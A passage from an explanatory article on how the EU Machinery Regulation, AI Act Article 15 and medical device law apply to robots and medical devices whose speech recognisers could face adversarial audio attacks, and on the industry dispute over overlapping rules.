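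The maker of a voice-controlled industrial robot will therefore look mainly to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15, and apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, expects manufacturers won't need separate assessments under the two laws, but cautions that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. According to a note from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's standards until there are specific standards for machinery. A vague AI Act standard on adversarial testing would then affect robots as well as pumps.

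The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data, and the hardware that gives access to them, against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of tampering. These provisions would cover tampering with a robot's speech recogniser, but an ultrasonic command leaves the software and stored data intact.

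Section 1.2.1 fits better. It requires control systems to withstand outside influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. It doesn't limit those attempts to networks or software, so it could cover an attack that uses sound. Like Article 15, it applies "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks". A manufacturer could argue that nobody would foresee a laser attack on a factory robot, though published demonstrations make that argument harder to defend.

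This duty may also apply to some medical devices. Under Article 1(12) of the Medical Device Regulation, a device that is also machinery must meet any machinery requirements that are more specific than the device rules, where a relevant hazard exists. A surgical robot probably counts as machinery, and a pump whose motor drives rollers may too. If these devices must meet section 1.2.1, their makers will have an explicit duty to ensure that they withstand malicious attempts, starting about 18 months before Article 15 applies.

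### Whether two laws are one too many

Medical device companies wanted the same treatment as machinery. MedTech Europe (2026), their trade association, argued for moving the AI requirements into the device laws to avoid overlapping obligations while keeping safety standards high. Team-NB, which represents notified bodies, gives an economic reason in its letter on cybersecurity. It fears that adding the Cyber Resilience Act to the two laws small companies already face will drive them out of the European market, leaving patients with fewer devices to choose from. Notified bodies are paid for assessments, so their objection to another layer of rules deserves some weight.

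Team-NB also opposes writing detailed technical requirements into law, because they go out of date faster than legislators can revise them. It cites the EU's directives on blood, cells and tissues as an example of rules that held back innovation. What the duty to follow the state of the art requires changes as attacks and defences change.

In the amendment's preamble, the European Union argues for a horizontal law, one that covers AI in every sector. Poor robustness and vulnerability to attack are risks that come from AI itself, and the European Union argues that the AI Act complements the product laws on these points without duplicating them. Manufacturers can also include the AI requirements in their existing risk and quality management. Attacks on speech recognisers support this argument, because the same open model can be used in a pump, a surgical robot and a car, and it would be wasteful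 for each sector to discover its weaknesses separately.

For adversarial audio, the case for applying the AI Act's general rules to medical devices is stronger. Article 15 of the Act does not duplicate the Medical Device Regulation here, because the Regulation has no provision on adversarial examples. Article 15 also isn't the kind of detailed rule that Team-NB warns about, since it names types of attack and leaves the methods to standards. Industry has a better case on documentation and quality management, where the two laws do overlap. The amendment addresses that overlap by requiring the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which AI Act duties can be limited because a product law protects people at least as well.

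The dispute is unresolved. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the device laws. According to Taylor Wessing, it would make those laws the main framework for medical devices and apply the AI Act to them only to a limited extent. Medical devices would then have roughly the same position under the AI Act as machinery has now. Patients would lose no protection if the revised laws adopted the wording of Article 15 of the AI Act, but if they only referred generally to the state of the art, each manufacturer would have to recognise for itself that someone might attack the microphone.
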